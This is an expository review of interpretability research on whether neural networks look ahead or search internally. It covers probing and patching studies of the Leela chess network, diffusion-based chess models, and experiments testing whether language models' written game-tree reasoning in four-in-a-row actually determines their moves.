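Probes can find information in a model's activations that has almost no effect on its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes could decode a couplet's coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tested. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the second line took the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, it almost never did, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

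In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states encode other answers it might have given. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write out solutions to multiple-choice mathematics problems. At each token, they sampled many alternative continuations and recorded how often each final answer came up. A linear probe on Llama's activations predicted these frequencies with a KL divergence of 0.11, where zero is a perfect prediction. A probe on a smaller Gemma model's activations for the same text had a divergence of 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85.

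Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about its possible answers beyond what another model extracts from the text. But the comparison used only ten problems, and part of the gap may come from differences between the two models. The probes' test tokens also came from the same solutions as their training tokens.

Zur and colleagues then tried to steer Llama towards answers it had not given. In one problem, the correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model concluded that there was a 3% loss. Adding a vector that favoured "3% profit" often changed the answer if it was added before the model wrote "loss", but almost never did afterwards. Until then, the model could evidently still switch to the other answer. But a model can be undecided between two answers without having worked through either, and an added vector can push it towards an answer it had not worked out itself.

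### Changing the value of the rejected move

To show that a network compares branches, an experimenter could change its internal value for the branch it rejects without changing the prompt. In the three-ply tree, with the pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2) on the left and (6, 5) and (9, 4) on the right, raising the 6 to 7.5 makes the right side worth 7.5, more than the left side's 7. The experimenter would run the network on this altered tree, save the activations that appear to hold the right side's value, and insert them into a run on the original tree. If the network compares the two values, its answer should change from left to right.

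That change alone would not be enough, because the saved activations might contain the finished decision "choose right". The experimenter should also insert them into a tree where the 7 on the left is replaced with 7.8. This makes the left side worth 7.8, so a network that compares values should still choose left. As a control, the experimenter can raise the 9 to 10.5, which leaves the right side worth 6. Inserting activations from that tree should not change the network's choice.

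| Left side's value in the prompt | Value inserted for the right side | Network compares values | Activations only favour "right" | Network ignores the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | left | left | left |
| 7 | 7.5 | right | right | left |
| 7.8 | 7.5 | left | right | left |

Only a network that compares the two sides would answer left, right, left. A network that chose right whenever the right side was worth more than 6.5, regardless of the left side's value, would match the fourth column.

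The experiment needs many trees, some listing one side first and some the other. Under masked attention, tokens on the side listed second can already contain information about the first, so a patch there may transfer more than one value. A failed patch would also be hard to interpret, because the original numbers are still in the prompt and later layers could use them to restore the old value. If the full pattern appeared, it would show that the network compares the rejected move with the chosen one, but not how it computed either value.

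## Chess networks that choose a move in one forward pass

The closest published work to that experiment is on chess. Some chess networks play at the level of a strong human using a single forward pass per move, and their developers trained them to win games rather than to serve as examples of search. Researchers have studied the networks of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) the most.

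### A network trained on the results of search

The chess engine Leela combines a transformer with Monte Carlo tree search. The transformer's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the policy head to decide which moves to explore and the value head to judge the positions it reaches. The experiments below mostly switch the search off and take the policy head's most probable move.

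Each of the 64 squares is a token, and every square can attend to every other. Jenner and colleagues used a version with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its policy head scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This design suggested that the network might also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

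The policy head learns from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself using search. At each position, the search visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and training pushes the policy head to reproduce each move's share of the visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, for example, the target for that move would be 75%.

When the network chooses a strong move, it may only be recalling which move tends to win in positions of that kind, because a search already compared the lines to produce its training targets. Memorising individual positions would not help it much, since a new game soon reaches positions it did not train on, but learning many general patterns might. However, the target for a position covers only the first move, not the later moves that made it good. If the network represents those later moves when it chooses the first, it did not copy them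 from that target.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play strong chess without a tree search, using evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional engine that relies heavily on search. The transformer chose a move by evaluating every legal move and looking no further ahead. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski point out that it was rated 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. They avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The strongest Leela network now available is rated about 2374 without search.

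### Selecting positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they filtered a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. These are positions from human games where only one move wins, each with the best line of play for both sides. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves, since a simple heuristic might be enough to find that move. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where the larger network gave each of the winning player's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

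In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the first and second land on g6 and the third on h4. The filters favoured puzzles like this. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Most of the effects below are weaker in puzzles where those two moves land on different squares.

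Patching also requires an altered version of each position. A program tried many small changes to the board, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that made the large network abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. An obvious change, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the knight's landing square, would have affected both networks. These edits play the same role as leaf swaps that change the correct move. However, the correct move after a leaf swap can be computed exactly, whereas the program selected these edits by their effect on the networks' outputs.

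### Signs of the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time, using activations from the altered board. In early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most. In late layers, it was the first move's landing square, which the policy head uses to score that move. In the layers between, the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the knight move depends on information the network stores at h4, a square that White will not use until the next turn.

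The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it differed from the first move's square. This may be because the reply is too obvious in these puzzles, or because suppressing the opponent's best answer does not make the first move any worse. Either way, the result provides little evidence about how the network handles a real choice by the opponent, which separates a game tree from a path.

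Much of the information passes through a single attention link. Head 12 in layer 12 has 4,096 links, one for every ordered pair of squares, including each square with itself. It often copies information along the link from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles whose first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 had a larger effect than removing this one.

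Other heads match how the pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. To test this, the team took puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move and blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that lands there. They left open the link to the piece's current square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

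The team also trained a probe to find the third move. Given the first move's landing square, the probe scores every other square by how well the two squares' vectors match, much as an attention head does. On held-out puzzles, it identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's own training cannot explain most of its accuracy. The 92% applies only to puzzles in which the network finds the winning line and the opponent's reply is close to forced.

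All of these tests follow the winning line, so Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead but not search. In a blog post about the study, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might examine one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by a heuristic. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

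### Calculation or multi-move patterns

A commenter on the post, p.b., suggested that the network has instead learned patterns that span several moves, and expanded on this explanation in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). For example, the network may have learned that the knight move to g6 often works when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. Patching h4 would disrupt such a network too, because the pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4.

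The two explanations predict different behaviour in cases that the training data did not cover. If training never included a piece that blocks this mate, a pattern recogniser would miss the block when such a piece appeared, whereas a network that worked through the moves would find it.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between learned patterns and a general algorithm. A network could learn a pattern for one exact set of squares, for all rook mates on the h-file, for all rook mates anywhere, or for any line in which a rook traps a valuable piece. Each step makes the pattern more like a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention-head results point to mechanisms that Leela uses across a broad range of positions.

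To test the pattern explanation, p.b. used composed chess problems, which differ from the positions that arise in ordinary games. The policy head found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems that remained after filtering, each of which had a single winning move. If the network were calculating, p.b. argued, deeper mates should be harder to solve, and the value head should give a high chance of winning whenever the network found a win. Instead, the network solved deeper mates more often. The value head put the chance of winning at around 40% for the mates the network solved, whatever their depth, and at around 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, this estimate dropped to zero, even though the policy head had picked the winning move.

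Jenner answered that many of these problems are probably too hard for the network, which may find the first move only because it looks natural. The weak network in Jenner's study helps to screen out such cases, since it would often find a natural move too. According to p.b., the results would also fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead contributes occasionally. Jenner similarly thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

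Accuracy falls with depth on ordinary puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues tested a newer Leela network on forced mates of different lengths and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move. A mate in five takes nine moves, five of them by the winning player.

| Mate in | Whole line correct | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
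| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer lines give more chances for error, so the middle column would fall even if every move were equally hard. The last column, which is not from the study, corrects for this by dividing each figure by the one above it. This assumes that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the first move. The estimated accuracy on the first move still falls from almost 100% to about 75%. A network with limited look-ahead would be expected to show this decline, but a pattern recogniser could too, because long patterns have more details and each one occurs less often in training.

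A cleaner test would control what the network learns. In a thought experiment, p.b. proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif left out of the mate-prediction examples only. A network that worked through its own predicted moves should still recognise mates that use the motif. Jenner expected that, for a narrow motif, the network would predict these mates correctly whether or not it searched ahead, because both outputs would draw on the same layers. The experiment might therefore not settle the dispute.

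### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz extended the tests to lines of five and seven moves and found weaker evidence of look-ahead for more distant moves. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Seven moves therefore seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, at least on forced lines like these puzzles.

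Cruz also found that the head linking the third move to the first links the fifth move to the first or third. It responds most strongly when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player then moves somewhere else. This happens over moves one to three and three to five, with some signs of it over moves five to seven. A mechanism that works at several depths is more general than a pattern memorised for particular squares. It is still specialised, since this head matters more in lines that end in checkmate and a different one matters more in lines that don't. Cruz does not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation for these results.

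Probes could also decode the opponent's moves from the network's activations, but patching them at those moves' squares had little direct effect. It is therefore unclear how the network accounts for the opponent's options.

Cruz then looked for rival lines, using puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about the next two moves on both lines. The two first moves and two third moves also had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of about four million puzzles qualified, and the published results come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

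For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and the same was true with the lines swapped. The network's choice of A therefore depended partly on information about a later move in B. The key attention head also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so reducing one move's weight raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose the network gives A and B 45% each and all other moves together 10%. If a patch halves B's weight before rescaling, A rises to 58%, although A's own weight has not changed. The experiment therefore does not show that the network combines information about the two lines anywhere before its output.

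The network may not need to compare moves before its output. In the leaf-value game, Max could score the left and right sides separately and then pick the higher score, which is the last step of value backup. A policy head's output performs that step automatically. It is still unclear whether each score reflects where its line leads. The experiment at the end of the previous section would test this by also improving the preferred line and checking that the network still chooses it. Cruz's patches correspond to the part of that experiment that weakens or strengthens the rival line, but they lack this control.

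### Separate pathways for candidate moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the internal computation of a newer Leela network. They trained sparse substitutes for its attention and feed-forward parts to break the computation into features that are easier to interpret. For each candidate move, they removed features one at a time and kept those whose removal most changed the move's probability. They call the selected features and the connections between them the move's reasoning pathway.

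The pathways of the network's top two moves were compared by taking up to 100 features for each move and dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Random positions from real games | 7.05% |
| Network confident in its top move | 1.63% |
| Network undecided between the two | 8.39% |
| Both moves made by the same piece | 13.7% |
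| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

The features also mainly affected others in the same pathway. In positions where the network was confident, removing an earlier feature changed a later feature in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but one in the other pathway by only 1.8%. The network therefore seems to process its candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction between them.

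In a case study by Lin and colleagues, White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. One feature, which marked squares defended by an enemy rook, was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. The move's probability therefore depended on whether the opponent could defend against it. When they removed a feature that detected White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They suggest that the network had given too much weight to defense.

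One would expect parallel pathways in a network that evaluates several moves and picks the one with the highest score, but they would also appear in a network that scores each move from patterns on the current board. Lin and colleagues note that the separation fits the design of the policy head, which scores each move from its start and destination squares. Each pathway is a set of features that support a first move, not a sequence of later positions. Some of their examples include later moves, but their measures of overlap do not test whether each pathway contains a continuation, or whether its score tracks the value of that continuation.

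Together, these pathways and Cruz's patches come close to being evidence that the network compares lines, but neither study shows that it picks the line with the higher internal value.

### Solutions lost in the last layers

A network that looks ahead correctly may still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the logit lens on the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had studied. This method applies the network's output stage to the activations at an earlier layer, showing which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

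Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The network also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the winner's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it could play the rest of the line. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check.

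A middle layer might have hit on the right move by chance, since the preferred move changes often from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, though a somewhat smaller one than in solved puzzles.
- Cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links.
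- A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

In some forgotten puzzles, patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move was on top just before the last layer. Cutting the single link removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these. Look-ahead was therefore necessary, in a good share of cases, for the solution that the network later dropped.

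In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, so the feed-forward part that follows must have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how much each layer favoured moves that protect the king, reduce the opponent's threats or create threats, and found that later layers put more weight on safety. They then found a direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

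That figure probably overstates how often the intervention uncovers a solution the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to involve sacrifices and attacks, so making the network less cautious can help even when there is no earlier solution to recover. The intervention added 519 solved puzzles but also made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect, which supports the link to safety, but the study does not trace the circuit that implements the preference.

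The preference may well be useful in normal play. In a tournament between the layers, the moves favored just before the last layer earned a rating of 1670, and the whole network's moves earned 2268, so the layer that discards some winning sacrifices also adds almost 600 points. Miłosz and colleagues found that better tactics did not make the newer network a stronger player. When they trained it further on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points.

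The quiet move in these positions is the network's own error, not a copy of what the training search would play. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle and found that it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network probably never trained on these positions, and it seems to have applied a preference that works in most games to positions where it fails.

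The same thing could happen in a leaf-value game. In the three-ply tree, with the pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2) on the left and (6, 5) and (9, 4) on the right, a network might correctly compute 7 for the left side and 6 for the right. If a late layer then steered it away from the side with the smallest ending, the 1, it would choose the right side. Swapping the 1 with the 7 or the 2 would not change its choice, so its *D* on this tree would be 0, the same as for a network that considered only the smallest ending. A low *D* therefore shows that later branches do not control the choice, but the network may still have evaluated them.

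The network also fails many puzzles that no layer solved, so a wrong move is not a sign of hidden look-ahead. Experimenters have to examine the activations to distinguish these failures from those in which some layer did find the solution. In the newer network, Miłosz and colleagues found that the right move ranked second in 71% of failures. Training through self-play recovered some of these near misses, but no solutions to which the original network had assigned a probability below about 5%.

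### Training a network to predict future positions

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffuSearch, a chess model that, unlike Leela, is explicitly trained to predict moves beyond the next one. For each training position, Stockfish supplied a line of best play, and the model learned to produce the next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply, and so on, up to four moves.

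DiffuSearch is a diffusion model that starts with the current position and a row of blank tokens for future moves and positions. It fills in all the blanks at once, then clears the least certain predictions and fills them in again. By default it does this 20 times. Every token can attend to every other, so a prediction about a later position can change the first move. The model then plays the first move and discards the rest.

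All the neural models in the comparison used small transformers of the same basic design. One chose a move directly, a second evaluated every legal move, and a third combined networks for moves and positions with a tree search of 100 simulations. The table shows results for models trained on data from 10,000 and 100,000 games.

| Model | Rating, 10,000 games | Puzzles solved | Rating, 100,000 games | Puzzles solved |
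|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice of move | 1075 | 4.0% | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Evaluation of each legal move | 1294 | 12.7% | 1521 | 24.3% |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 1186 | 6.9% | 1469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.5% | 1995 | 58.5% |

DiffuSearch clearly beat the tree search, but that search was weak. With the larger training set, the tree search was rated only two points higher than choosing a move directly. Stockfish, whose search produced the training lines, was rated 2689 in the same tournament. In a separate test, the tree search's accuracy stopped improving after about 50 simulations, which Ye, Wu and colleagues attribute to errors in the network that evaluates positions. DiffuSearch's advantage shows that learning to predict how a game will continue can help more than adding a search to a poor evaluator, but it doesn't show that this prediction can replace a good search.

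The term "implicit search" is also used for DiffuSearch, but in a different sense from the one used here. DiffuSearch runs several forward passes and stores its guesses between them as tokens for moves and positions. It refines one line of play and does not keep a set of alternatives to compare. Its method is therefore closer to written look-ahead than to search within a single forward pass.

Ye, Wu and colleagues also varied the future lines used in training, and measured how often the model picked the same move as Stockfish.

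| Future lines in training | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| None, direct choice of move | 22.1% |
| Stockfish's moves, without the resulting positions | 15.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves with the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves with the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Positions that followed correctly from the moves produced nearly all of the improvement, even when the later moves were random. A line of random moves gives little information about whether the first move was good, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning how moves change the board, and only a small part from learning strong continuations. The model may use its predicted line to choose the first move, but higher accuracy alone does not show this. Since the line consists of readable tokens, an experimenter could test this by replacing a predicted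 reply partway through and checking whether the first move changes.

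## Whether written search determines the move

When a language model writes out its search, researchers can delete or change part of the text and have the model choose its move again. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with models playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, on any empty square (unlike in Connect Four), and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer than chess in training data, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

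The tournament had 27 models, and each pair played four games. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was accessible. These models, all from 2025 or earlier, produced 9,696 chains of thought, one per turn, in 1,092 games.

### From prose to a game tree

GPT-5 read each chain of thought and built a game tree from the moves considered in it. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4), that the opponent might reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and that (0,3) is another option. The tree then has two first moves, one with two replies and one with none. To check the method, a person built trees by hand for 140 chains of thought. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-built one in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6%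 of cases.

The written trees were shallow. Their maximum depth, averaged over turns, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 ply across models, with a mean of 1.78. The hand-built trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 opponent replies, so at least three quarters of those moves had no written reply.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence for search, but the setting lengthens all of the model's reasoning, including its reading of the board. Across models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, and depth added no predictive power beyond that. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth rose together.

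### Four rules for choosing a move

To find out how the trees related to the moves, Chen and colleagues fitted four choice rules to each model's play. All four score a position *s* with the same kind of function:

$$h(s)=w_0\,(c_{\text{self}}-c_{\text{opp}})+\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,(C_{\text{self}}\,n_{i,\text{self}}-C_{\text{opp}}\,n_{i,\text{opp}})$$

Here *c* measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre, and *n<sub>i</sub>* counts unblocked patterns such as three in a row. The factor *C* applies to whichever player moves next and equals 1 for the other player. The fit determines *C* and the weights *w*.

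The discount rule combines a position's own score with the value backed up from the positions below it:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\times\begin{cases}\max_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the model moves at } s\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves at } s\end{cases}$$

At a leaf of the written tree, *V(s)* is *h(s)*. Setting γ to 1 gives the full-tree rule, which is ordinary minimax on the written tree. Setting it to 0 gives the myopic rule, which scores the position right after each first move and ignores the written replies. The no-tree rule also uses only *h(s)*, but it considers every legal first move, including those the model did not write down.

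Suppose a chain of thought considers two moves, P and Q, and gives two replies to each:

| First move | Score right after the move | Scores after the replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 or 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 |

The myopic rule ranks P above Q, and the full-tree rule does the reverse. Under the discount rule, P has value 6 − 5γ and Q has value 4 − γ, so P ranks higher when γ is below one half. If a third legal move scored 7 but did not appear in the text, the no-tree rule would rank it highest.

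Models don't always play the move a rule ranks highest, so each rule gives probabilities:

$$P(\text{move }i)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

In the example, the myopic rule gives P an 88% probability, and the full-tree rule gives Q an 88% probability. If the model plays P, the myopic rule predicted its move better.

### What the fits show

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule alone. Both rules beat the no-tree rule, so the candidates listed in the text do help predict the move. The best value of γ in the discount rule was close to 0 for every model.

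With a more general set of board patterns, the myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ was now above 0 for three of them: 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. For these models, the estimated weight of deeper positions therefore depends on the choice of patterns.

The myopic rule counts unblocked rows of three for the opponent, which mean that the opponent can win on the next turn. It can therefore reject a move that allows an immediate loss without evaluating the reply. A good fit shows only that the written replies add little to what the patterns already capture, so the model may still take into account what the opponent can do.

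The uneven trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. Suppose move X scores 5 and move Y scores 4, and the opponent's best reply would lower each by 2. A player who looked ahead would choose X, by 3 to 2. But if the text gives the reply only for X, the full-tree rule compares 3 for X with 4 for Y and predicts Y. The myopic rule predicts X, so the choice counts in its favor even though the player looked ahead. The factor *C* can correct for some of this, because it depends on whose turn it is.

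Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the rules apart by simulating players that followed either the full-tree or the myopic rule on the extracted trees. With each type of player, the fits identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models. But the simulated full-tree players used exactly the replies in the text, so this check doesn't cover a player who considers replies without writing them down. Repeating the comparison on turns where every candidate has a written reply would be fairer.

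### Deleting parts of the reasoning

For three models, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the written reasoning and measured how often the move changed. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph with its role, its candidate move, and the depth of every move it simulated. The researchers gave each model the shortened reasoning as if the model had written it, ended the reasoning there, and allowed at most 64 tokens for the move, which left almost no room for new analysis.

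The table shows the percentage of turns on which the move changed, for the three models in order. The right-hand column is a control in which the researchers edited the longest branch about a move the model had not chosen.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Longest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| The same, but with first-ply paragraphs restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
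| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, but these models often played a different move when the whole branch was removed. The written reasoning therefore influences the choice. Restoring the paragraphs that simulate only first moves brought back nearly all of the original choices, and restoring deeper text made almost no further difference.

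The last row is a weaker test of deep text than it seems. According to the paper's description of the edits, the only deeper paragraphs restored in that row are those limited to the opponent's replies. Paragraphs that trace a move, the reply and the next move stay out because they mix several depths. The middle row is more informative, because the models still made the same choice at least 95% of the time when every paragraph about later moves was missing from the chosen branch.

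The control shows only that deleting a long passage doesn't by itself disrupt the model. It can't show whether the model compared the two branches, because a perfect minimax player would also keep its move if the rejected branch were deleted.

### Three other ways to get the same result

Chen and colleagues infer that models write out deep look-ahead but fail to act on it. However, a paragraph about the first move may already contain the result of deeper analysis. A model might examine a reply and a counter-reply, then write "so (2,4) looks strong". That sentence mentions only a first move, so under the editing rule it would return with the shallow text. The same applies to sentences that compare two candidate moves. If the deeper lines produced such a verdict, they determined the move, and deleting them afterwards would make no difference because the verdict would remain.

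Alternatively, the model may recompute the missing part. The board is still in the prompt, and the experiments on immediate answers showed that models can do some calculation without writing it down. Other passages may also contain the same information. For example, if the chosen move blocks a threat, the text about a different candidate may show that it lets the opponent win on that square.

Finally, the restored text may matter only because it mentions the move. Deleting a whole branch removes the reasons for a move and also takes the move off the list of options. To separate these effects, an experimenter could restore only a neutral sentence, such as "I could play at (2,4)". If that brought back most of the original moves, the evaluation in the first-ply paragraphs would matter little too.

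Changing values is more informative than deleting text. Take the three-ply tree with the pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2) on the left and (6, 5) and (9, 4) on the right. A model writes that Max would get 8 or 7 on the left, depending on Min's reply, and then that the left side is worth 7. It does the same for the right side and gets 6. The experimenter can change the 7 to a 2 in the detailed line, in the verdict, or in both:

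| Detailed line | Verdict on the left side | Model follows the verdict | Model backs up the detailed lines | Model recalculates from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | left | left | left |
| 2 | 7 | left | right | left |
| 7 | 2 | right | left | left |
| 2 | 2 | right | right | left |

The deletion test resembles the second row, where only the deeper text is disturbed and the verdict is intact. A model that keeps its move there may still have needed the detailed lines to reach the verdict. To check, the experimenter would change the detailed line, cut the text off before the verdict, and let the model continue. If it now writes that the left side is worth 2 and chooses right, the deeper line controls the move. As a control, the experimenter could change the 8 to a 13, which should not affect the choice because Min would still allow only 7. The difference between how often the move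 changes after each edit is *D*, applied to the written search instead of the prompt.

The fits make it harder to explain away the deletion results, because the full-tree rule should have fit better if the verdicts were based on deep lines. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that most of these models gave little weight to the later moves they wrote about. Those moves may still have had some influence on the models' choices or on the verdicts.

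### How people play the same game

The choice rules come from a study of human players, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). It estimated that people plan 4 to 6 plies ahead in four-in-a-row, and that they plan further as they improve.

Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred these trees from the players' moves. They built a program that searches the game, scores positions by their patterns, and passes the scores back up the tree. It also drops unpromising branches, adds random noise and sometimes misses a pattern. They adjusted its settings until its moves resembled a given player's, then took the length of the best line in its search as that player's planning depth. For 40 people playing each other, the program predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting.

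Other measurements support the idea that people search in a similar way to the program. The size of the program's search helped predict how long a person took over a move, with a correlation of 0.35. In a smaller experiment with ten people, the squares the program examined matched where players looked, with a correlation of 0.54. The estimated depth of players' search rose when they had 20 seconds for a move instead of 5, though they didn't play better.

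In a training experiment, 30 people gained about 90 rating points over five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile game.

The figure of 4 to 6 plies is less certain than the finding that depth increases with expertise. Players reported looking less far ahead than that. The program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates but still shows the increase. The program also adds noise at every step, so it plans the later moves of a line only loosely.

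Comparing 4 to 6 plies for people with 1.78 for language models therefore mixes two measures. The human figure includes unspoken thoughts but depends on the search program, while the figure for language models covers only what they wrote. The full-tree rule could also fit people's moves more easily, because the program could build whatever tree best explained them, whereas for language models the rule had to use the tree in the text. Fitting the same program to the language models' moves, without reading their reasoning, would give a more direct comparison.

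People don't always search deeply either. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model of shallow planning in newcomers with an expert model that searches about five plies deep. The expert model's depth comes from the four-in-a-row data, so it doesn't independently support the 2023 estimate.

### Why deeper text might go unused

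Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the myopia. A transformer may have difficulty tracking a tree and passing values up it when the relevant sentences are far apart. It may instead have learned to react to obvious threats. Or it may discount distant positions because its predictions of them are unreliable, which could be sensible. Training also puts little pressure on a model to drop deliberation that doesn't affect its answer.

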